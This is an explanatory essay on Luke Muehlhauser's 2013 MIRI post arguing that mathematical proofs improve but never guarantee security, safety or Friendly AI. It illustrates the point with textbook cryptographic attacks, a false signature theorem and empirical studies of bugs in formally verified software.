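# Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 post "Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness"

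## What the post argues and what came before it

On 3 October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a short post on the institute's blog. He argued that a mathematical proof can make people more confident than they could otherwise be that a computer system is secure, safe or "Friendly", but can never make them certain.

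MIRI is a non-profit organisation that studies how to get good outcomes from AI more intelligent than humans. Muehlhauser (2013) announced its change of name from the Singularity Institute in January of that year, in *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)*. The institute published much of its research directly on its blog. *MIRI's October Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2013) listed the post as one of two new "research analyses" and called its conclusion "our message", so the post can fairly be read as the institute's position as well as that of Muehlhauser, its director. He remained director until May 2015, when he left for a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell, as Krakovna (2015) reported in *MIRI's New Executive Director*.

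### Proofs, specifications and an empty list

Friendly AI is MIRI's older term for a highly capable AI whose goals and actions are good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, coined it. The capital F marks it as a technical term. According to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the Alignment Forum website, such an AI need not be personable or even sentient.

Proving anything about a computer system first requires a specification, a formal statement of what the system must do or must never do. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, describe it as the intent behind a program, put into a formal language. Formal verification is proving mathematically that a model of the program or design meets its specification. Its appeal over ordinary testing is that a proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas a program that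 passes a thousand tests may still crash on the next input.

Suppose a program is meant to sort a list of numbers, and its specification requires only that no number in the output come before a smaller one. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list is useless for sorting, but one can easily prove that it meets this specification for every input, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, a program that takes a century to finish would meet the specification.

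Bursuc and colleagues came across such gaps in specifications in practice. They collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs together with proofs that the programs were correct. When they inspected a sample of the specifications they had translated from one formal language to another, they found a handful with trivial solutions. Some of these had lost a condition in translation, and others had been incomplete since a human first wrote them.

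A proof can also contain a mistake, but this is much less likely in a machine-checked proof, where a program such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle has checked every step. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) quotes the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who said in 1991 that referees of such papers "need not bother about correctness" and can ask whether the result is interesting and new. But checking would not have caught the empty list, because the proof about it was correct. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of a textbook on verification, says that a programmer can prove that a program satisfies a specification but cannot prove that the specification is the right one, since the real requirement is an informal idea in somebody's head. The chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." A careful programmer can write the specification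 in two different ways and prove the two equivalent, which builds some confidence, though both versions could contain the same oversight.

### What "provably" meant in 2010 and 2011

People who worked on verification already knew all of this. Muehlhauser had reason to spell it out because critics believed his institute was promising, or demanding, a guarantee.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was one of them. The institute had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind). He had for a time held the title of Director of Research at the institute, and he was still an adviser. In the autumn of 2010, people influenced by the institute filled the comments under a post about his AI work. Many of them told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everybody. One compared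 going ahead when "not 100% sure that it's safe" to committing the Holocaust.

On 29 October Goertzel (2010) replied at length in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who makes progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably end the human race. Goertzel had found no careful statement of the argument for this idea, so he assembled one from what he had heard and read. It made four claims. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans. Second, human values are complex and fragile, so copying them slightly wrong could end badly. Third, an AGI of a certain intelligence would be fairly likely to improve itself very fast, with little hope of anyone stopping it. Fourth, if an AGI that improved itself this way began from a design that was not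 provably Friendly, the result would probably have no respect for human life. Goertzel thought the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He used his own wording and was careful not to attribute the argument to anyone in particular, so the essay is better evidence of how the institute came across than of what its staff believed.

Still, the impression had some basis. The *FAI FAQ draft*, which predates the name change, lists three elements of the institute's approach to Friendly AI, one of which is that the design should be "mathematically rigorous and proof-apt". That is much weaker than a demand for proven safety, but a reader could easily mistake it for one.

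Goertzel complained that people rarely made clear what "provably" meant. He pointed out that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, so the term could at most describe an AGI whose safety follows from mathematical arguments and assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He wondered whether that party would be the great majority of scientists or the institute itself.

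He also doubted that anyone could produce such a proof. The theory of computation describes ideal machines, but real computers are physical, so a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. "Friendliness" and "safety" are nebulous, and nobody knows how to turn them into a precise goal *G* for a theorem. He also strongly suspected that any system with high general intelligence and a realistic amount of computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched his own design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to build. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, later repeated that guaranteeing Friendliness was probably impossible by any method, but denied that the only options were therefore to hold AGI back or plunge ahead blindly.

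Wei Dai, a programmer known for a widely used library of cryptographic code, was more sympathetic to the institute's fears but had a different worry. In November 2011 Muehlhauser, who had just become executive director, invited readers of the discussion site LessWrong to submit questions for him to answer on video. In that thread Dai wrote that he was afraid someone would prove a design safe, and then either the proof or its formal definition of safety would turn out to be wrong. He said this happens a lot in cryptography, even after decades of research into how to do such proofs. He expected a proof of Friendliness to be harder to get right than a proof about a cryptographic scheme, probably by a wide margin, and he did not expect to have decades to learn from mistakes. For background he recommended a review by Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011), *Provable Security in the Real World*,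 which discusses protocols that remain open to attacks outside the scope of the formal analysis.

Another reader objected that proofs about ordinary algorithms do not seem to fail as often as proofs about cryptography, and asked why Friendliness should resemble cryptography. This is a good objection about errors in proofs, but Dai seems to be right about definitions. The specification of a sorting program fits in two lines, and nobody is trying to get around it. A definition of security has to cover what a clever opponent will do, and a definition of Friendliness would have to hold up against a system more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

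Muehlhauser's 2013 post raises the same two worries as Dai's comment, that the proof may be wrong and that the definition may be wrong, and both men reached them through cryptography. There is no known evidence that the comment prompted the post. Muehlhauser does not cite Dai, and he thanks only Yudkowsky and Louie Helm, then MIRI's deputy director, for feedback. Cryptographers had been raising the same doubts for years, so he could easily have taken them from the literature.

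### From security to safety to Friendliness

Muehlhauser begins the post with "provable security", the practice of defining security formally and proving that a cryptographic system meets the definition, given stated assumptions. He finds the name misleading, especially for non-experts, and gives three reasons, each with historical examples from cryptography.

- The proofs rest on a hardness assumption, which is the unproven belief that nobody can solve a given mathematical problem in practical time. For the encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the problem is finding the factors of a large number.
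- The formal security requirements may leave out something that an attacker can do or see.
- The proof may simply be wrong, as happened with a "provably secure" signature scheme that other researchers broke two years later.

He then concludes that no system can be provably secure "in the strongest sense", and here he gives only two reasons. Nobody can be 100% certain that the security requirements are the right ones, and nobody can be 100% certain that the proof has no error. He raises the same doubts about software that engineers call "provably safe" because they have formally verified some or all of it. The safety specification may not capture everything people care about, and a long verification may contain a mistake. He argues that both doubts would also apply to AGI, even if researchers found what looked like solutions to all the known open problems of Friendly AI. Their formal specification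 of Friendliness might leave out something that matters, and their reasoning might contain a mistake.

Muehlhauser drops the hardness assumption when he moves from encryption to software in general, and he does not explain why. An innocent explanation is that a proof that a program sorts correctly, for example, does not depend on any unsolved problem in mathematics, so the assumption has no obvious place there. But such a proof still depends on other assumptions. It concerns a model of the program, and it applies to the actual machine only if the processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes, the memory holds its contents, and the surroundings behave as they do in the model. Engineers might prove, for instance, that a car's software always brakes when the sensor reports an obstacle. If mud covered the sensor, the theorem would still be true but would not help.

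For an AI, the counterpart of the hardness assumption is a set of assumptions about hardware and environment. Goertzel recognized this in 2010, when he wrote of proofs that hold only given reasonable assumptions about physics and the AI's environment, and on this point his list of doubts is more complete than Muehlhauser's. These assumptions are arguably worse than the cryptographer's, because a mathematician may one day settle whether factoring is hard, but no proof can settle whether a chip will work as designed next year. An AGI powerful enough to matter would also change its surroundings, perhaps so much that assumptions that were true when it started would become false. Muehlhauser comes close to the issue in a footnote, where he supposes that Yudkowsky had in mind proofs about an AI's internal structure and not about its behaviour in the physical world.

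A simple calculation shows why the omission matters. Let *a* be the probability that some assumption behind a proof is false, *s* the probability that the specification misses something important, and *e* the probability of an error in the proof. If none of these problems occurs, the system does what its builders wanted, so the probability that it does is at least 1 − (*a* + *s* + *e*), whether or not the problems are independent. With invented figures of 5% for *a*, 10% for *s* and 1% for *e*, the builders can be at least 84% confident. If a machine checks the proof and *e* falls to nearly zero, that figure rises only to 85%, though someone who left out *a* would put it at 90%.

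Muehlhauser gives no figures, and his argument does not need them, because he sets out to show only that the doubt is never zero. This is a modest claim, since nobody can be 100% certain of a long sum done by hand either, and people rely on such sums every day. A builder would want to know how large the doubt is and how much a proof reduces it. Muehlhauser says little about the "improve" half of his title. He writes that formal proofs offer more precision than any other method available and usefully complement testing, and he refers the reader to other publications for support.

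Specifying Friendliness seems to Muehlhauser much harder than specifying security or safety, because it takes "a heavy dose of philosophy" and humans are notoriously bad at philosophy. He argues this in only one bracketed sentence, but the *FAI FAQ draft* contains an example that illustrates it. "Maximize human happiness" sounds simple because it contains few words, but philosophers and scientists have tried for centuries to explain exactly what it means, without success, and nobody has made it rigorous enough for a programmer to use. A superintelligent machine would nonetheless act on what its designers had written, not on what they had hoped it meant. The empty list example has the same problem, but a programmer who writes a sorting specification can look at the output, see the mistake and add the missing condition. Dai doubted that people specifying Friendliness would have the time to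 do that.

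## Rabin's encryption: what a security proof assumes and leaves out

The first example in MIRI's post is Michael Rabin's encryption scheme, which is simple enough to work through with small numbers, including the proof. It is a public-key system, so anybody can encrypt a message to a user but only that user can decrypt it. The user, Alice, picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product *n*. To send her a message, Bob writes it as a number *m*, squares it, divides by *n* and sends the remainder as the ciphertext, *c* = *m*² mod *n*.

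Suppose Alice's primes are 7 and 11, so that *n* = 77. Bob's message is 10. He squares it to get 100, divides by 77, and sends the remainder, 23. To decrypt it, Alice needs the square roots of 23 modulo 77, which are 10, 32, 45 and 67. Knowing the primes makes this easy. She finds two roots modulo 7 (3 and 4) and two modulo 11 (1 and 10), and each of the four ways of pairing them gives one root modulo 77. Then she picks the root that makes sense as a message.

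Rabin proved that anyone who can do this without the primes can also find the primes. This type of proof, called a reduction, shows that whoever breaks the system can also solve some problem that people believe is hard. Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, explain it with a character named Sam, who has a program that takes *n* and *c* and returns one square root. Sam wants to factor 77. He picks a random number, say 10, squares it, and gives the program 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77.

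Suppose the program returns 32. Since 32² and 10² leave the same remainder, their difference, which equals (32 − 10) × (32 + 10), or 22 × 42, is a multiple of 77. Neither 22 nor 42 is a multiple of 77, so one must contain the factor 11 and the other the factor 7. Sam computes the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77, which is quick even for enormous numbers, and gets 11. An answer of 45 would have given him 7. An answer of 10 or 67 is useless, because he already had 10, and 67 is −10 modulo 77. The program receives only 23, which all four roots produce, so its answer can't depend on which root Sam started from, and each try has a 1 in 2 chance of working. The chance that ten tries all fail is 1 in 1,024.

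Nobody could give such a proof for the older and more famous RSA system, which raises the message to a power *e* instead of squaring it. There might be a way to undo RSA without factoring *n*, and Koblitz and Menezes cite later work suggesting that the two problems are not equivalent.

However, Rabin's theorem applies to recovering a randomly chosen message, and real messages are seldom random. If an eavesdropper knows that Bob is sending either 10 or 20, she can read the message without factoring anything. She squares both numbers modulo 77, gets 23 and 15, and checks which one matches the ciphertext.

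### Asking Alice to decrypt

Sam needed a program that finds square roots modulo *n*, and Alice's own computer runs one. Anyone who can get her to decrypt ciphertexts of their choosing can therefore follow Sam's procedure and factor *n*. This is a chosen-ciphertext attack. Muehlhauser credits the observation to Ron Rivest, by way of a 1980 paper by Hugh Williams, and writes that it would make breaking the system "much easier". This is an understatement, because ten decryptions give the attacker a better than 99.9% chance of learning the primes, which would let them read every past and future message encrypted under that key. The weakness comes directly from the proof, since the attack uses the same steps that the proof uses to turn a decryption program into a factoring program.

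This kind of attack does less damage to plain RSA because it reveals one message but not Alice's key. An attacker who wants the message *m* behind a ciphertext *c* can pick a random number *s*, multiply *c* by *s* to the power *e*, and ask Alice to decrypt the result. She gets *m* × *s*, which means nothing to her, and the attacker divides by *s* to recover *m*.

Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography*, imagine how a stranger could get Alice to decrypt someone else's message. Cynthia, a businesswoman, intercepts her competitor Bob's encrypted bid for a job and disguises the ciphertext. She sends it to Alice, claiming that it is one of her own old messages and that she has lost the original. Alice's computer does not recognise the ciphertext as Bob's, so it decrypts the message and sends Cynthia the result.

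In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker needs even less cooperation than that. The version of RSA he attacked required each message to have a certain format, and a server would reply with an error if a decrypted message had the wrong one. Each reply revealed one bit of information about the decrypted message, and he found a way to collect enough bits to recover the message.

As a toy example, let *n* be 989, which is 23 × 43, and let a properly formatted message be any number below 100. The attacker has intercepted a ciphertext *c* but does not know that the message is 57.

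1. He picks a multiplier *s*, multiplies *c* by *s* to the power *e*, and sends the result to the server, which decrypts it to *s* × 57 mod 989.
2. He tries 2, 3, 4 and so on. Every multiplier up to 17 brings an error, because the server gets a number of 100 or more.
3. The multiplier 18 brings no error, since 18 × 57 is 1,026, which leaves 37. Only messages from 0 to 5 or from 55 to 60 would have passed with 18.
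4. The earlier error with 17 rules out 0 to 5 and 59 to 64. Four candidates remain, 55 to 58.
5. He tries 35, which brings no error and leaves 57 and 58. Then he tries 52, which does bring an error, and only 57 is left.

The attack took about a million messages against real keys, but servers reply automatically, even to a suspicious number of messages. Koblitz and Menezes (2004) point out that standards bodies had approved the protocol. In their simplified account, the format is a row of zeros at the front of the number, and the message is a secret key that would decrypt the rest of the conversation.

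An attacker can also watch the machine itself instead of using its replies. A side channel is information that leaks from a system's physical operation, such as its timing, power use or radiation. A simple RSA program works through the secret exponent one binary digit at a time, squaring a number at every digit and doing an extra multiplication only when the digit is 1. Someone who measures how much power the chip draws may be able to see the extra multiplications and read off the key. The reduction doesn't rule out this attack, because its attacker model (the part of a security definition that sets out what the attacker can see and do) includes only the numbers that go in and come out.

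Closing one leak can open another. An engineer might add a dummy multiplication whenever the digit is 0, so that every digit takes the same time and power. But *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) explains that an attacker who can make the chip glitch at a chosen moment can then exploit the dummy multiplications. A glitch spoils the answer only if it hits a real multiplication, so an undamaged answer reveals that the digit is 0.

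### How far better definitions help

Cryptographers responded in the 1980s, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced encryption that mixes a random number into every message, along with much stricter definitions of security. In the definition now used for chosen-ciphertext attacks, the attacker picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. He may have anything else decrypted, before or after receiving it, and the system counts as secure only if he still cannot guess which message was encrypted noticeably more than half the time.

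This definition rules out the eavesdropper's trick with 10 and 20, because encrypting the same message twice now gives different results. Random padding also weakens Rivest's attack. If Bob attaches a random number to his message before squaring, Alice's computer strips it off after decrypting, and the attacker never sees the full square root he needs for factoring. Koblitz and Menezes, two of the field's best-known critics, concede that a protocol shown to be secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks would have withstood Bleichenbacher's attack.

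Later security definitions rule out the failures in Muehlhauser's two main examples, and a reader could reasonably complain that the post does not mention this. But the improved definitions have had problems too, which supports his case. In 2001 James Manger attacked RSA-OAEP, a form of RSA designed to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. He used the type of error message, or the time the computer took to reject a ciphertext, and the formal model included neither. In 2009 three cryptographers found that the standard chosen-ciphertext definition, which researchers had relied on for years, was ambiguous in several details.

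Programmers have also extended proofs to cover some side channels. In 2017, a team of French researchers released HACL\*, a cryptographic library that the Firefox browser uses. Its machine-checked proofs show that the code never branches on a secret value or uses one to choose a memory address, which are the usual ways for a secret to affect a program's running time.

Keys can also leak in other ways. In 2024 Boru Chen and colleagues published an attack called GoFetch on Apple's M-series processors. To save time, these chips predict what data a program will need next and fetch it early, treating any value in memory that looks like an address as if it were one. The researchers chose inputs so that such a value would appear only if their guess about part of a key was right, then detected whether the chip had fetched the data. They extracted keys from several programs that followed the same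 rules about branches and addresses. They did not target HACL\*, but a proof that code follows those rules would not have stopped the attack, because the proof's model leaves out this processor behavior.

Sometimes a proof leaves out a mathematical detail rather than a physical one. Two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate. Both then display a six-digit number, which their owner compares to check for tampering. Yehuda Lindell published a proof of this procedure's security in 2009. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it on all Bluetooth implementations. The devices computed the six digits from the *x* coordinates alone, so an intruder could replace both *y* coordinates with zero and the digits would still match. A quarter of the time, both devices got the key 0. Lindell's proof had treated the points as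 abstract objects with no coordinates. In that model, as Koblitz and Menezes explain in their 2019 survey, the tampering would almost certainly have made the two displays differ.

### The assumption underneath

Even if the attacker model were perfect, Rabin's proof would still depend on the assumption that factoring is hard. In their 2010 paper, Koblitz and Menezes observe that an unconditional security proof for any public-key system would also prove P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Roughly, P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A computer can quickly check a guess at Alice's key, so if P and NP were the same, it could also find the key quickly. A proof that no computer can find the key quickly would therefore prove that P and NP differ.

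AI systems have recently come unexpectedly close to this problem. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The next day, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, but the problem was still open. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish Rabin's assumption that factoring is hard, since factoring could be easy even if P and NP differ. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast factoring algorithm for quantum computers, though nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to threaten real keys.

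Because of that prospect, governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, much of which relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical lattice problem is to find a secret list of numbers from many linear equations, each with a small random error. School algebra would recover the secret if not for the errors, which appeared to make the problem hard even for a quantum computer. To make keys smaller and faster to use, designers often give the lattice a repeating structure, built from *k* blocks of size *n*. The US standards agency NIST has adopted two such systems, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

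On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. The company used unreleased Claude models to find it, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the running time in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of blocks, it grows roughly as *n* to a power proportional to log *n*, which is far slower than exponential growth. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 squares the number of steps in an attack that takes 2 to the power *n* steps, but multiplies it by only about 131,000 in an attack that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps.

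Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that these structured problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer count as hard for quantum computers. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA remain unbroken, because growth rates leave out constant factors, which are enormous here. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards, making it vastly slower than previously known attacks that were already infeasible. Both standards also keep *n* at 256 and add blocks to increase security, whereas the algorithm gains its advantage as *n* grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, since they were more likely to lose data through a mistake in a rushed change.

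CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether improvements will ever reduce the work needed to break the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems, at the highest security level each application can support. It also encouraged hybrids of schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one failed assumption would not necessarily break the whole system. The panel was encouraged that Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices and no better non-quantum attack on mainstream systems of either kind. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the research and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

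The reductions still hold, so breaking such a system is still at least as hard as solving the lattice problem behind it, but people now have less reason to believe that the lattice problem is hard. Something similar happened in October, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about logic puzzles on which theorists had built many other results. That had no practical effect either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

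In a joint statement on 2 December, US agencies revealed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat" and did not identify the systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the accompanying advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves, a popular alternative to RSA, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The advice did not single out RSA, which is mildly reassuring about factoring. But this is one engineer's reading, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays advice from the head of the internet company Cloudflare to assume that RSA is affected too. NIST's expression of confidence does not seem to cover these unpublished findings.

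Many proofs treat a hash function, which scrambles any input into a short string of digits, as a perfectly random function, although everyone knows that no real program can be one. Systems that use the Fiat-Shamir method, for example, rely on this idealisation. In an interactive proof, one party convinces another that a computation gave a certain result by answering random challenges. The Fiat-Shamir method replaces the challenges with the output of a hash function, so nobody has to be there to pose them.

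For years the known counterexamples were protocols that researchers had designed to fail, and in 2004 Koblitz and Menezes argued that such work supported the idealisation. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke a standard protocol that people use in practice. Whichever real hash function the protocol used, they could write a program that computed the same function internally and so predicted the challenge. They could then produce a valid-looking proof that the program had given an output it had not given. A truly random function would have been safe, because nobody could write it into a program. The attack works only if the victim accepts a program that the attacker has written or altered.

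## Wrong proofs and verified software

None of the failures described so far came from a mistake in a proof, but such mistakes do happen. Muehlhauser's example is a digital signature scheme that other researchers broke after two years. In MIRI's post he calls it OMS and blames an undetected error in a four-page proof. That error was real, but it was in a proof about a different scheme.

### A false theorem about signatures

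In *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing* (2007), Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues proposed two schemes for internet routers that pass data along a chain. Both merge the routers' signatures into one short signature. In the ordered multisignature scheme (OMS), every router signs the same message, and the result also proves the order in which they signed. In the identity-based sequential aggregate signature scheme (IBSAS), each router can sign a different message, and its address serves as its public key. Hwang, Lee and Yung broke IBSAS in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme* (2009). Their attack does not work on OMS, which relies on an older and much better studied assumption.

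Muehlhauser's source was Koblitz and Menezes, who had themselves confused the two schemes. They corrected this in a version of their paper dated 9 August 2010, three years before the post, and noted that a companion article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* needed the same correction. Muehlhauser presumably worked from an uncorrected copy.

The security argument for IBSAS began with a reduction showing that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a problem called M-LRSW. Hwang and colleagues found nothing wrong with that reduction. Because M-LRSW was a new variant of an earlier problem, Boldyreva and colleagues also offered a proof that it was hard, but the theorem they claimed to prove (Theorem 5.1) was false.

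The problem uses a group of points, which anyone can add together or multiply by whole numbers. The number of points is a large prime *p*. Given *P* and *rP*, nobody knows a practical way to find the multiplier *r*. The points *P*, *U* and *V* are public, and so are *aP* and *bP*, but the numbers *a* and *b* are secret, and so is the point *abP*. The solver may send numbers to an oracle, a black box that knows the secrets. For each number *m*, the oracle picks a new random *r* and returns three points:

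*X* = *mrU* + *abP*, *Y* = *rV* + *abP*, *Z* = *rP*

To win, the solver must produce three points of the same form for a number *m*′ that he never sent. In the signature scheme, *m* corresponds to the message and *abP* to the signer's secret key, which the random terms are supposed to hide. Winning therefore amounts to forging a signature on a new message.

Suppose the solver sends 2 and 3. He then combines the two answers as follows:

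| Answer for *m* = 2 | Answer for *m* = 3 | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ = 2*r*₁*U* + *abP* | *X*₂ = 3*r*₂*U* + *abP* | −3*X*₁ + 4*X*₂ = 6(2*r*₂ − *r*₁)*U* + *abP* |
| *Y*₁ = *r*₁*V* + *abP* | *Y*₂ = *r*₂*V* + *abP* | −*Y*₁ + 2*Y*₂ = (2*r*₂ − *r*₁)*V* + *abP* |
| *Z*₁ = *r*₁*P* | *Z*₂ = *r*₂*P* | −*Z*₁ + 2*Z*₂ = (2*r*₂ − *r*₁)*P* |

The last column is a valid answer for *m*′ = 6, with 2*r*₂ − *r*₁ in place of the random number. The solver only adds and subtracts multiples of points that the oracle gave him, and never learns *r*₁, *r*₂ or *abP*.

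The trick works because every *X* and every *Y* contains exactly one copy of *abP*. If the solver combines two of them with weights that add up to 1, such as −3 and 4, the result also contains exactly one copy. For any other *m*′, he finds the weights for *Y* and *Z* by solving β₁ + β₂ = 1 and β₁/*m*₁ + β₂/*m*₂ = 1/*m*′, and the weights for *X* follow from them. Fractions are not a problem, because one can always divide modulo a prime. Hwang and colleagues point out that the original LRSW problem resists this attack because its oracle builds every part of an answer from a new random point, so two answers have no fixed piece in common.

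According to Theorem 5.1, a solver who uses only the basic operations of the group needs about √*p* steps. With *p* around 2^160, a usual size at the time, that is 2^80 steps, or about a million billion billion. The attack takes two questions and a few additions. Koblitz and Menezes call the theorem "dramatically false" and say its proof is hard to read. The proof in effect covers only an attacker who asks questions, tries combinations more or less at random and waits for two points to coincide. It leaves out the fact that *p* is public, which lets the attacker do arithmetic with the multipliers and "even solve an equation or two". This failure is worse than the one in the Bluetooth proof, which was correct about its abstract points, because the attack on M-LRSW uses only operations that the theorem's own model allows.

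Boldyreva and colleagues withdrew the scheme and proposed a replacement in a revised version of their paper, with a new assumption and a new proof that it holds in the same idealised model. They concede that the assumption is not particularly natural and suggest regarding the new scheme as secure only in that model.

Muehlhauser named the wrong scheme, but his point still holds, since experts did publish a false theorem in support of a security claim. The case also supports his doubts about hardness assumptions, because one such assumption failed, although the experts believed they had backed it with a proof.

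### Letting a machine check

The natural reply is that people should let machines check their proofs. A sound proof checker would have rejected the proof of Theorem 5.1, and the people who wrote that proof would have had to find out why.

Machine checking matters most for long proofs. If one in 10,000 steps in handwritten proofs contains an unnoticed mistake, a ten-step proof has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a 10,000-step proof has a 63% chance. A machine checks every step with the same program, so length hardly matters. Yudkowsky made this point in a 2005 mailing-list comment, on the one condition that the underlying logic be consistent. Muehlhauser added the comment to his 2013 post a year after publishing it.

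One of the best-known examples of verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs can do with the machine. Klein and a dozen co-authors (2009) announced a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so on supported processors users no longer have to trust the compiler. The proofs also show that no program can change data (integrity) or read it (confidentiality) without permission.

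The seL4 proofs still leave much uncovered. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, and Heiser (2026) notes that the verification applies only to systems running on a single processor core.

The best evidence on how such proofs hold up comes from deliberate searches for bugs. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that generates random but valid C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the others was almost certainly wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

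One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in its front end, the unverified part that reads the source code. One bug caused a test of whether −1 was less than or equal to a value of 0 or 1 to wrongly return false. They also found two bugs in the code CompCert generated for PowerPC processors, as well as a handful of crashes.

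But the researchers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which rearranges a program to make it faster. In GCC, a widely used compiler without such a proof, 49 of the 79 bugs they reported were in the middle end. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to some of the code where the front-end bugs had been. The researchers then spent about six years of processor time testing the new version and could not get it to produce wrong code.

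In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems keep copies of data on several servers, which follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent even when messages go missing. The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols, although they searched specifically for protocol bugs and the work took more than eight months.

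Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and counted 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. The comparison is rough because those systems are much larger and have many more features and many more users to report problems. Still, protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so finding no protocol bugs in three verified systems is impressive. The researchers attribute this to redundancy. A programmer's mistake in verified code survives only if a mistake in the specification or the tools happens to hide it.

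### The errors that remain

Most of the bugs in these studies were in unverified code. Verdi, for example, began overwriting its saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new copy, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed both. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one.

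The same pattern appeared in 2026 in lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer removed the theorems and documentation, so that the code's origin would not discourage a tester, and then asked a Claude agent to break it. Claude ran the program on malformed inputs about 105 million times and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a 156-byte file could crash the program if the size listed for its contents was several exabytes, and the part of the program that reads this size had no proofs.

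Engineers can deal with this kind of bug by verifying more of the code, as CompCert's developer did. In the meantime, they can at least say clearly what the proofs don't cover. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) argues that users of libcrux, a cryptographic library, did not get that information. He lists 13 vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

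The other four were in the specifications and proofs themselves, which is more worrying. They included a wrong constant and a missing step for ML-KEM, and a wrong specification of multiplication for ML-DSA that undermined other proofs. The library's maker, Cryspen, had responded to an earlier version of the paper in February with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) quotes Cryspen as writing in that response that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code. Cryspen also acknowledged in it that it had not yet verified all of libcrux. Kobeissi added the four later, in a major rewrite of the paper, so Cryspen's statement does not address them.

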